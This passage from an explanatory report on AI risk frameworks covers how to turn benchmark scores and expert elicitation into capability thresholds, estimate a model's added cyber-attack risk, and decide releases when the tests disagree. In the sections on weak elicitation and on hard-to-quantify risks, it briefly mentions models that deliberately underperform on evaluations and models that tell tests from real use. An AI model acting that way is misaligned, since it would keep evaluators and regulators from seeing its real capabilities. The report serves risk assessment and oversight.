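Both methods rely on expert judgement. Under Campos and colleagues' method, experts decide which scenarios are worth modelling, how probable each step is, and which test results would signal a change. Caputo and colleagues also need experts to decide whether a risk is suitable to quantify and to pick the representative scenarios. Both teams want the public and its governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues suggest finding out what people accept by surveying those affected or studying the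 risks they already take. They also doubt that companies can estimate what malicious groups are able to do, and would leave that to governments. In the example, the figure of 20 groups should therefore come from an intelligence or cyber-security agency, not the developer.

### From a benchmark score to u

To use the pairs, a developer needs a way to get from a test score to u. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes one. For each step of an attack, analysts pick the benchmark whose tasks most resemble that step and rank its tasks by difficulty. They then choose about five of the tasks and, for each, ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete the step using a model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The answers give points on a curve, from which the developer can read the probability for a model with any score.

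Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company and must create and install malware. They used five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. Without AI, the group had a 25 per cent chance of success. Experts put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of late 2024, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that had mastered the benchmark.

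If every other step of the attack stays the same, the chance of the whole attack rises in the same proportion. The late-2024 models would then have had a u of 1.2 to 1.4, and a model that mastered the benchmark would have a u of 1.6 to 2.6. In the invented example, a model with a u of 1.2 needs no safeguards, but a model with a u of 1.4 and no safeguards would add 0.0008, twice its share. The experts assumed that the criminals could already use the model freely, so their figures are estimates of u, and the developer has to measure e separately.

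These figures are weak evidence about any real model. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers had to discard data from two because of misunderstandings. But the calculation shows that small changes matter. A model that improves each of three steps by 44 per cent has a u of about 3, although no single step looks alarming. In their cyber work, SaferAI's researchers don't estimate AI's effect on steps that attackers already complete more than 85 per cent of the time, because there is little room for improvement. But raising a step's success rate from 85 to 100 per cent gives a u of 1.18, which on its own would use up nearly 90 per cent of the developer's share without safeguards.

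The link between score and u can break in several ways.

When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, the benchmark is saturated and its score no longer distinguishes between them. A model with u = 3 and one with u = 11 could both score 98 per cent. The score then shows only that u is at least as high as the value for the hardest task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore accepts only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum. A developer that ties a threshold to a benchmark should choose a harder replacement, and ask experts about its tasks, before the first one saturates.

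**Weak elicitation.** Under-elicitation, which the EU Code warns about, can be large. When Cybench's creators tested eight models without guidance, none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. When the UK AI Security Institute gave some of the same models custom software support, they reliably solved most tasks of up to 32 minutes. If the experts' curve is correct, a developer that relied on the first result would have set u too low. Such underestimates also affect every step and scenario at once. SaferAI's researchers expect that this uncertainty, whether from lack of effort or from a model that deliberately underperforms, would outweigh every other number in their risk models if they included it explicitly.

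A score also goes out of date when a released model gains new abilities. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long inputs and so can help with biological weapons using information that was never in their training data. They want developers to repeat the tests, with as much effort as real attackers would make, at fixed intervals and whenever training compute has grown by a set amount. Testing every old model with every new tool would be expensive, so Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group.

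The two groups of experts in the malware pilot disagreed about what the scores meant. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought that building malware requires solving many connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, and they recommend human uplift studies instead.

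### The safety margin

Because these errors mostly make a model look less dangerous than it is, the trigger for stronger safeguards should be below the value of u at which the developer actually needs them. Suppose the developer believes its tests may understate u by up to a third. A model whose true u is 3 could then appear to have a u of 2:

3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2

The developer should therefore treat any model that measures 2 or more as needing safeguards stronger than 90 per cent. By the same calculation, the limit of 11 becomes a trigger at a measured 7.3. If the first trigger stayed at 3, a model that measured 2.9 would need only 90 per cent safeguards, but its true u could be 4.35. It would then add 0.00067 a year, about two-thirds more than its share.

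In the malware pilot, the experts' differing estimates for a model that had mastered Cybench correspond to a u of between 1.6 and 2.6. With a trigger at 2, stronger safeguards would be necessary under the higher estimate but not the lower one. A careful developer would use the higher estimate.

With this margin, no model could pass without safeguards, because two-thirds of 1.2 is 0.8 and a model that gives attackers no help at all already has a u of 1. If a model that tests at a u of 1 could really have a u of 1.5, the developer would need safeguards that remove at least 60 per cent of the increase, even if the model seems harmless. A margin of a third is probably too large for weak models, which may clearly fail even simple tasks. But a developer that wants to release a model without safeguards needs much more accurate tests than one that uses safeguards.

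Caputo and colleagues want safety buffers to match the likely measurement error and to grow as a system moves into higher tiers, with stronger evidence required to shrink them. The example supports using larger buffers at higher tiers. If a developer believes its safeguards remove 90 per cent of the increase but they actually remove 88, a model with u = 3 adds 20 per cent more risk than its share allows. If it believes they remove 98 per cent but they remove 96, a model with u = 11 adds twice its share. The same error of two percentage points produces five times as much excess risk at the higher level, so the developer needs a margin for e as well as for u.

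### When the threat changes

A capability threshold is correct only for the threat the analysts assumed. If the number of attempts rises from 20 to 40 a year, the baseline risk doubles to 0.004 and the rule becomes (u − 1) × (1 − e) ≤ 0.1. The thresholds change as follows.

| Safeguards remove (e) | Highest u, 20 attempts | Trigger, as measured | Highest u, 40 attempts | Trigger, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
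| Nothing | 1.2 | None possible | 1.1 | None possible |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 98% | 11 | 7.3 | 6 | 4 |

A model with u = 3 behind 90 per cent safeguards was exactly at its limit. After the change it adds 0.0008 a year, although the model and its filters are the same. Its developer would have to raise e to 95 per cent or withdraw the model, and can do neither if it has published the weights.

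The thresholds can also loosen. If better defences halved the chance of success without AI to 1 in 20,000, 90 per cent safeguards would permit a u of 5 with the original 20 attempts.

The safeguards required also depend on why attempts have doubled. In the table, criminals have become more active for reasons unrelated to the model. If the model itself attracts 20 more groups, the extra attempts count as part of the risk it adds. With u = 3, the yearly risk without safeguards would then be 40 × 3/10,000 = 0.012, compared with 0.002 in a world without the model. Safeguards would have to remove 96 per cent of the 0.01 increase. The formula in the example omits this effect because u multiplies only the chance of success.

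*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different cyber-attacks, each with separate figures for the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. In these models, AI raised the risk through all four factors, but their relative contributions varied by attack and no factor consistently contributed the most.

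Caputo and colleagues point out that if a model's abilities have stayed roughly constant, analysts can combine the old test results with new information about the threat instead of testing the model again. They would reassess the risk if a skilled new malicious group appeared or somebody found a new way around a model's restrictions. Campos and colleagues would have developers watch external risk indicators, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime.

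A developer could build this into its framework by publishing thresholds for several levels of threat. The table above is a small example. If the national cyber-security agency counted 40 attempts in a year, the second set of thresholds would apply immediately, and the developer wouldn't have to negotiate a policy change while a model was waiting for release.

### Errors that thresholds inherit

A derived threshold can be no better than its risk model. Suppose the chance of success without AI is 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in 10,000 that the risk model assumes. A model with u = 3 and 90 per cent safeguards would pass every test but add a risk of 0.004, ten times its share. People who saw only the threshold would have no reason to suspect the error, and the precise figure might make them more confident than a vague one would.

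The developers of these methods accept much of this objection. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their nine models for decisions at this stage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists specific weaknesses, several of which would make thresholds too lax. It assumes, for simplicity, that attackers use only the modelled routes. Its method will probably underestimate total risk where rare attacks do extreme damage, and it leaves out the possibility that more groups will attack as success becomes more likely.

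They reply that other people can at least find the errors. A company that sets a threshold by discussion also makes assumptions about the number of attackers and the strength of its filters, but outsiders can't see those assumptions. In the example, a critic can dispute the 20 groups, the 1 in 10,000 or the 90 per cent separately, and anyone can calculate how much the thresholds would move. In the malware pilot, the method showed that much of the disagreement was about whether puzzles resemble real attacks, which researchers can investigate.

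Limited evidence suggests that reviewers notice mistakes. SaferAI's researchers gave a cyber-security expert twelve probabilities to check, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. But this was one expert checking one set of figures, and it shows only that he could recognise planted errors, not that reviewers would catch a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

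Observation can correct some of the figures, but not the most important one, the rate of severe attacks. In the example, an attack causing EUR 1 billion in damage would happen about once in 500 years without AI, so nobody could tell from the record whether a model had raised that rate by a fifth. Attempts are frequent enough to study: at 20 a year, an agency would have about 200 after a decade. If the developer published its risk model with its thresholds, the agency could compare the number of attempts, and how far the attackers got, with the model's predictions. Until such comparisons exist, it would be reasonable to use derived thresholds to tighten a company's existing limits, but to require much better evidence before using them to loosen those limits.

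## Estimating the risk of a particular model

Derived thresholds depend on calculations that analysts make before they have a finished model. Once a company has the model and its safeguards, it can estimate that model's risk directly and compare the result with the company's share of the risk tolerance. The formula for added risk stays the same, but the inputs are now the company's estimates for that one model, each with a range of error. Those ranges can change whether the risk is judged acceptable, even when the central estimates put it well within the company's share.

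### From scenarios to a distribution

Murray and colleagues built their nine cyber risk models in six steps, and a company could follow the same steps for its own model.

They first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They graded attackers from amateurs to the most capable states, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, rare in the historical record, too similar to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. The remaining nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Favouring attacks with a long record gives analysts more data, but makes them less likely to consider attacks that only AI would make possible.

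Next they broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network or moving through it. In their risk models an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the probabilities of the steps. Each one is the probability that a step succeeds given that the previous step did, so the experts don't have to assume that the steps are independent.

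The third step was to set baseline values for attacks made without AI, using records from security companies, police and government agencies. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks, so the sources gave widely different values for the same statistic. Much of the data was two or three years old. That suited Murray and colleagues because it mostly came from before criminals widely used AI, but later analysts will have no recent data from a period without AI.

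For the fourth step, they looked at 24 cyber-security benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to trick an employee into giving up a password, so for that kind of step the experts had to extrapolate from technical tasks.

The experts then estimated how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each value. They used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is similar to the one *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends. Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group then discusses the answers to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, without having to agree, and everyone privately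 estimates again.

This takes a lot of work. One scenario had ten values to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then do it again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts.

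The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of results. Drawing every value in a run from the same expert keeps a pessimist's estimates together, so disagreement between experts is reflected in the spread of the results instead of averaging out.

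In the invented cyber-attack example, the added risk is the product of four quantities: the number of attempts, the chance of success without AI, the increase u − 1, and the share of that increase which gets past the safeguards, 1 − e. Take a model with u = 3 behind safeguards that remove 95 per cent of the increase. The central estimate is:

20 × 1/10,000 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.0002

The estimate of 0.0002 is half the developer's share of 0.0004. Suppose each of the four quantities could be about three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the simulation would give a median of 0.0002 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.00002 to 0.002, about tenfold in each direction. If all four errors had the same cause and moved together, the interval would extend about a hundredfold in each direction.

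A company using Murray and colleagues' method would need to make two changes before comparing the result with this tolerance. Their risk models give the expected loss in dollars per year, whereas the tolerance limits the chance of a single event that costs at least EUR 1 billion. Their figures also leave out safeguards, which they suggest adding as another factor in the multiplication.

### How far the experts disagreed

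The disagreement is clearest in the earlier malware pilot, because Murray and colleagues published the individual answers. For an AI model that could solve the second-hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group estimated the criminals' chance of success at 55, 60 and 60 per cent, while the two in the other group both said 33 per cent. The chance without AI was 25 per cent, so if nothing else in the attack changed, u was about 2.4 in the first group and 1.3 in the second. In the invented example, a model with the lower u would need safeguards that remove about 38 per cent of the increase, and one with the higher u about 86 per cent.

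Discussion did not close that gap, because the experts talked only within their own group. It did help with misunderstandings. After the discussion, one expert lowered their answer for the easiest puzzle from 75 per cent to 30. But agreement within a group is weak evidence when another group, given the same material, has agreed on something else.

In the larger ransomware study, the nine experts differed much more about quantities than about probabilities. A probability can't exceed 100 per cent, but the number of attackers and the damage per attack have no upper limit. The experts' disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, which is a problem because a company most needs to know the risk of its most capable models.

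Experts were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. An expert who finds that their estimate is far from everyone else's should generally give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, where 1 is perfect, and got scores from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the value without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

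The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. Because these differences multiply, the two sets of total risk estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two of the eight scenarios that only the language model estimated, the AI models of late 2025 seemed to reduce the risk. The language model's reasoning was that current tools would hinder attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the effect to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so pulled down the average. A company that used simulated experts for a release decision would need to check for this error, because it makes a model look safer.

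Agreement between human and simulated experts does not show that the human experts were right, and Murray and colleagues did not compare their results with later attacks. Nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgement for accidents that have hardly ever happened, but they can combine it with failure rates for pumps and valves. Nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates.

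### What one good trial leaves open

The nearest thing to a check on such estimates is an experiment in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

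Before the results were known, experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent (5 of 76 people) and 5.2 per cent (4 of 77). The forecasts were about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but if anything the AI group did slightly worse.

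Even so, the trial is consistent with the forecast ratio of 2.25. It had so few successes that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Halving the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale would take about four times as many participants, or some 600.

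Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution. But the estimate fits their finding that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages they tracked.

Suppose a trial with hackers had given these same figures for u in the invented example. At 0.74 the developer would need no safeguards. At 1.42 it would need safeguards that remove 52 per cent of the increase, and at 2.62 about 88 per cent. Eight weeks of careful work would therefore leave the developer unsure whether it needed strong safeguards or none. The trial would be more useful as evidence against much higher values. A developer whose experts had guessed u = 11 would have good reason to lower the figure, at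 least for those models and those users.

It would have less reason to do so for newer models. The participants struggled most with a task that required the AI to work out DNA sequences, which the models often got wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that more specialised tools, such as Biomni Lab, have since greatly reduced this kind of error. Most participants were students with four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Two new models came out during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and a company assessing a model a generation or two later should take the warning seriously.

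The trial is also evidence about how much weight to give expert forecasts, which overstated the danger in this case. Hong and colleagues cite other evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of interventions in social science. One trial can't show that forecasts about cyber-attacks err in the same direction, but a company can record its experts' predictions about trials like this one and widen the experts' ranges if the results keep falling outside them.

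### Median, mean or upper percentile

Because a simulation produces a distribution and a tolerance is a single number, someone has to decide which point of the distribution to compare with the tolerance. In the example, which uses a lognormal distribution (one in which a tenfold overestimate is as likely as a tenfold underestimate), the median is 0.0002, but a few very high values raise the mean to about 0.00053. The table shows how the choice affects a developer with a share of 0.0004. The last column assumes that the spread, measured as a ratio, stays the same when the safeguards improve.

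| Figure compared with the share | Value | Verdict | Safeguards (e) needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0002 | Passes | 90% |
| Mean | 0.00053 | Fails | 96.3% |
| 95th percentile | 0.002 | Fails | 99% |

There is also about a 31 per cent chance that the true added risk exceeds 0.0004. The model is probably within its share, but its expected risk is a third too high. Unless the framework specifies in advance which figure to use, a manager can justify either launching or delaying by choosing which of these facts to report.

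The mean is arguably the best single figure for a model's risk because it gives the overall chance of disaster implied by the analysts' beliefs. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that a model adds no risk, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it adds a 0.01 chance of disaster a year. The median is zero, but the added chance of a disaster next year, given what the analysts believe, is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is the mean. People who have agreed to bear a certain chance of disaster would want to know that figure.

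Means can also be added across models, which is generally not true of medians. In the example, the cyber tolerance is 0.004 for all ten models together. If all ten were like this one, their medians would add up to 0.002, and the regulator would think half the tolerance was unused, but their means would add up to 0.0053, which is over the limit. Dividing a tolerance into shares therefore only works if everyone reports the mean.

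The drawback of the mean is that it depends heavily on extreme values, about which the experts know least. If the four errors in the example were perfectly correlated, the median would still be 0.0002, but the mean would rise to about 0.01, or 25 times the developer's share. If instead the experts narrowed their range to a factor of three either way, the mean would fall to about 0.00025 and the model would pass. A developer that uses the mean therefore benefits from confident experts, whether or not their confidence is justified. The problem also arises in practice, since the ranges in the ransomware study were so skewed that the mean lay above the middle half of the results, as it narrowly does in the example.

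An upper percentile gives more protection, but a developer can lower it even more easily by claiming to be more certain. Upper percentiles also can't be added across models, because the sum of ten models' 95th percentiles would be reached only if all ten were much worse than expected at once. And if a developer has already raised u from a measured 2 to 3 as a safety margin, using an upper percentile would allow for much of the same error twice.

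A reasonable rule would be to compare the mean with the share, and to publish the 95th percentile as well, with its own looser limit. The framework should also set a minimum width for the experts' ranges, based on how far off past estimates have been. Murray and colleagues add that experts are bad at imagining extreme losses when asked for an average, so analysts should estimate the most damaging attacks separately.

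### Estimates in bands

Many companies won't have the data for a simulation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers them a coarser method, adapted from one that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors assign each scenario a likelihood band and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They use bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would suggest more precision than anyone has.

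The method aims to cover many dangers rather than analyse a few in depth. Assessors work through a list of the AI system's characteristics: its capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each characteristic at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They trace paths forward from the system to a harm and backward from a harm to the system. They have to consider harm from the system's failures as well as its skills, for example when it plans very well but misunderstands the side effects of its plan.

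This would catch scenarios that Murray and colleagues' selection left out, but it would be less precise. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest bands that may be an order of magnitude wide. If one band ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, a model with an added risk of 0.0002 would fall in the same band as one with 0.0009, though the share of 0.0004 lies between them. The result is clear only if the whole band is above or below the tolerance. A company that plans to use bands should therefore set its tolerances at the edges of the bands, or treat any band that contains the tolerance as a failure.

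When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasoning and settle on the highest reasonable estimate. This amounts to choosing an upper percentile, so the results will tend to be more cautious than a mean. Their spreadsheet for applying the method was still an early version in its first user tests in 2025. They do not report comparing the method's estimates with later events.

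### Risks that resist a number

These methods suit cyber-attacks fairly well because criminals already attack, and AI changes how often and how successfully they do it. Loss of control has no past cases to start from. The formula in the example multiplies an existing risk by u, so if the risk without AI is zero, the result is also zero. Analysts would have to choose an absolute probability instead. Murray and colleagues faced the same problem with cyber-attacks that don't happen yet, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant.

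More testing doesn't fully solve this. A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if people use it a million times a day. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as in the tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

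The risk from manipulation is also hard to estimate, because the harm is hard to measure. A ransomware attack succeeds or fails, and the victim can work out the cost. A campaign that makes many people slightly more distrustful has no clear point of success, and nobody can rerun an election without the campaign to see what it changed. Analysts could measure how far a chatbot shifts opinions in an experiment, but they could not easily say how large a shift, in how many people, equals the EUR 1 billion event in the risk tolerance.

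Harm to people's rights can often be counted, but a tolerance that limits the probability of a rare event doesn't suit harm that may be close to certain. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of medical AI whose diagnoses are worse for one group of patients. The bias spreads if many hospitals use similar systems, and doctors come to rely on them. A hospital could instead limit the difference in missed diagnoses between that group and other patients. It should measure the group separately, because an average over all patients could improve while that group's care got worse.

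For risks like these, a company may have only verbal scores such as "low" or "moderate". It can still use them to rank scenarios and study the worst first. If the same people use the same definitions each time, it can also tell whether one version of a model is more worrying than the last. The company can also set a limit in the same terms, for instance a rule that it won't release a model with a "high" score for loss of control. Such a rule is a proper acceptance criterion as long as the company has written down, with examples, what counts as high.

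A verbal score can't show that a risk is within a numerical share, such as each model's 0.0002 for loss of control in the example. Publishing a table that defines "low" as, for example, less than 1 in 10,000 a year helps only if the assessors used the table when they chose the word and had evidence for the number. Otherwise the company has turned an impression into a probability after the fact. It would be more accurate to record that it has no numerical estimate for that risk and to leave that row of the total empty.

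## Deciding when the threshold and the estimate disagree

A developer that has derived a capability threshold and then estimated the risk of a finished model has two tests for whether to release it. The model passes the threshold test if its safeguards are as strong as its capability requires. It passes the risk test if its estimated risk is within the developer's share of the tolerance. A model can pass both tests, fail both, or pass only one.

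| | Estimated risk within the share | Estimated risk above the share |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards meet the requirement | Proceed | Conflict (Case A) |
| Safeguards fall short | Conflict (Case B) | Do not proceed |

A framework needs a precedence rule for the two conflicts, and the choice of rule can decide whether a model is released.

### Two conflicts in the cyber-attack example

Both cases use the invented example, in which the developer may add at most 0.0004 to the yearly chance of a cyber-attack that causes EUR 1 billion in damage. The model in each case triples attackers' chance of success (u = 3). At that level, the developer's threshold requires safeguards that remove at least 90 per cent of the increase.

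Case A is the model whose risk the developer has just estimated. Its safeguards remove 95 per cent of the increase, so it passes the threshold. It would still pass if the tests had understated u by a third, because a true u of 4.5 requires safeguards that remove only 94.3 per cent of the increase. But its mean added risk is 0.00053, a third more than the developer's share.

In Case B the safeguards remove only 85 per cent, so the model fails the threshold. However, the developer sells access only to customers it has vetted, and it expects just 4 of the 20 yearly attempts to come from groups that can use the model. The other 16 groups attack without it and so don't count towards the risk it adds. The central estimate is:

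4 × 1/10,000 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.00012

If the estimate is as uncertain as in Case A, the mean is about 0.00032, which is within the share.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (90% required) | 95%, passes | 85%, fails |
| Attempts a year with the model | 20 | 4 |
| Median added risk | 0.0002 | 0.00012 |
| Mean added risk (limit 0.0004) | 0.00053, fails | 0.00032, passes |
| Chance that the true risk exceeds 0.0004 | 31% | 19% |

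Five precedence rules would treat these models differently. "Stop" in the table means the developer may not release the model in its present form.

| Precedence rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests must pass | Stop | Stop |
| The threshold decides and the estimate informs | Proceed | Stop |
| The estimate decides and the threshold only triggers it | Stop | Proceed |
| Disagreement leads to more testing or referral | Hold | Hold |
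| Someone weighs all the evidence together | Either | Either |

### Requiring both tests to pass

If a model must pass both tests, each test can make up for a weakness in the other. The estimate in Case B depends on a guess about who will get through the vetting, and strong filters limit the damage if the guess is wrong. The mean in Case A reflects the chance that several inputs are too low at once, which the threshold doesn't. Aviation regulators also combine a numerical limit with their rule against single failures.

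The drawback is that a safe model has two chances to fail. If each test wrongly stopped one safe model in 20 and the errors were independent, the two together would stop nearly one in ten. The rule also seems to give the developer in Case B no credit for vetting its customers.

But a developer that fails one test can change the release and try again. In Case B it could strengthen the safeguards from 85 to 90 per cent, which would also lower the mean to about 0.00021. In Case A it could sell the model only to vetted customers. If that cut attempts from 20 to 4 a year, the mean would fall to about 0.00011, and the model would pass both tests. So vetting does count under this rule, as long as the developer doesn't use it to make up for weak filters.

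### Letting the threshold decide

Following Koessler and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now would mean releasing the model in Case A and stopping the one in Case B. The argument for this is that the estimate is too imprecise to overrule a test. In Case A the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.00002 to 0.002. A manager who blocked the release because the mean was 0.00053 instead of 0.0004 would be acting on a difference far smaller than the error in the estimate. Outside testers can repeat a capability test or an attack on a filter, but they can't repeat an expert's guess in the same way.

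However, the developer derived the threshold from the same uncertain figures, including the 20 attempts and the 1 in 10,000 chance of success. It used a single value for each, which hid the uncertainty without reducing it. A model with u = 3 and safeguards of exactly 90 per cent has a central added risk of 0.0004 but a mean of about 0.0011. The threshold therefore allows a mean risk more than two and a half times the developer's share. Following the threshold in Case A means preferring a cruder version of the same calculation.

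Supporters can reply that an estimate can influence a decision without automatically blocking a release. The framework could require the board to approve, in writing, any release whose estimated risk is above the share, and require staff to recalculate the threshold within three months. That would constrain the board if outsiders could read its reasons. If the board always approved, the estimate would have no effect.

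### Letting the estimate decide

In this arrangement, the developer uses the capability threshold only to identify which models need an estimate. Both models need one because they are well above the level at which the developer doesn't need safeguards. The developer then releases the model in Case B and stops the one in Case A.

The strongest argument for this rule is that the tolerance limits harm, and only the estimate accounts for everything that affects harm, including who can use the model. The threshold applies to the model in Case B as if all 20 groups had access to it. The rule also lets a developer choose whichever mix of filters, vetting and account checks reduces the risk most cheaply.

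The problem is that whoever makes the estimate effectively makes the decision. In Case B, each additional attempt per year raises the mean by about 0.00008. A fifth attempt would use up the share and a sixth would exceed it, but nobody can predict to within one or two how many criminal groups will get an account through a front company or a stolen password. In Case A, the verdict would reverse if the experts were more confident, even without new evidence about the model.

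A framework can limit this by using outside estimators and by requiring the result to hold under less favourable assumptions, such as twice the expected number of attempts. With eight attempts, the mean in Case B would be 0.00064, so the developer would have to stop that model too. With precautions like these, the rule gives the same answers in both cases as requiring a model to pass both tests.

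### More testing or an outside decision

A framework can instead treat disagreement as a sign that one of the tests has left something out, and delay the model's release until someone finds out what. The developer would test the disputed assumption or refer the case to a body named in the framework, such as a regulator or an independent panel. In Case B, testers could pose as customers with false papers and count how many get accounts.

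In Case A, one more test may not bring the mean below the share. The spread comes from four uncertain inputs. If the developer learned the exact value of one of them, and the median didn't change, the mean would still be about 0.00042, slightly above the share. The developer would have to learn two of the four exactly to bring the mean down to about 0.00033.

Another objection to this rule is that it postpones the decision and lets the developer keep testing until it gets the result it wants. A framework can reduce that danger by fixing the number of rounds, the deadline and the panel's membership before any dispute arises. The framework also needs a default decision for when the deadline passes without an answer. Without one, the rule is more a procedure for investigating conflicts than a way to decide them, so it works best combined with another rule.

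### Weighing all the evidence

Under the most flexible rule, decision-makers consider both the threshold and the estimate but need not follow either. They also consider evidence that neither test uses, such as the developer's record of incidents and how easily it could withdraw the model. This flexibility is useful in practice because a model that runs only on the developer's servers is much easier to withdraw than one whose weights anyone can download.

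They might release the model in Case A because its filters are strong, and stop the one in Case B because its safety depends on a single assumption about customers. Or they might stop the first and release the second, because the chance of exceeding the share is 31 per cent in Case A and only 19 per cent in Case B. The main objection to the rule is that both decisions are defensible. An outsider can't predict the decision or show that it was wrong, and a company under pressure to launch can nearly always find a set of weights that permits it.

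The rule seems reasonable for an independent body but risky for a company that is judging its own product. The usual defense of the rule is that decision-makers can publish their reasons and that US nuclear regulators already decide in this way, but those regulators don't own the power plants.

### What each mistake costs

One way to choose between stopping and proceeding is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the true added risk exceeds the share, and suppose that wrongly proceeding costs R times as much as wrongly stopping. The expected cost of proceeding is then p × R, and the expected cost of stopping is 1 − p. The developer should stop if:

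p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + R)

If R is 100, the developer should stop once p passes 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The table shows other ratios.

| Cost of wrongly proceeding, relative to wrongly stopping | Stop if the chance exceeds | Case A (31%) | Case B (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Proceed | Proceed |
| 3 | 25% | Stop | Proceed |
| 10 | 9% | Stop | Stop |
| 100 | 1% | Stop | Stop |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Stop | Stop |

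The decision changes at a ratio of about 2.2 in Case A and about 4 in Case B. People who disagree about whether the right ratio is 10 or 1,000 can therefore still agree to stop both models.

A ratio of 100 is much stricter than either test. If the uncertainty stays the same, the median risk has to be about one twenty-sixth of the share for the chance of exceeding the share to fall to 1 per cent. The model in Case A would need safeguards that remove 99.6 per cent of the increase. Selling the model only to vetted customers would let it pass both tests, but the chance of exceeding the share would still be 5 per cent.

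Whether 100 is a sensible ratio depends on what "wrongly proceeding" means. Here it means releasing a model whose risk is above the share, which usually doesn't lead to a disaster. Suppose the true added risk is 0.002, five times the share. If each disaster costs EUR 1 billion, the expected loss is EUR 2 million a year, EUR 1.6 million more than the tolerance allows. For the ratio to be 100, wrongly stopping would have to cost only EUR 16,000, which is implausibly little for a frontier model. A ratio that high needs some other justification, for example that attacks might cause far more than EUR 1 billion in damage or kill people, or that the developer might be unable to withdraw the model.

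The calculation also treats every excess alike, so a true risk of 0.00041 counts as much as one of 0.04. The mean avoids this by counting each possible risk in proportion to its size. The cost ratio is more useful as a check on the final decision. Anyone who thinks a wrong release is at least three times as bad as a wrong delay has a reason to hold back the model in Case A, even if they distrust the exact estimate.

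The company should not choose the ratio, because most of the damage from an attack falls on other people. If the ratio is 100 for society but the company would bear only a hundredth of the damage, its own ratio is 1. It would then proceed unless the chance of exceeding the share was above 50 per cent, so it would release both models.

### Two verdicts from the same tests

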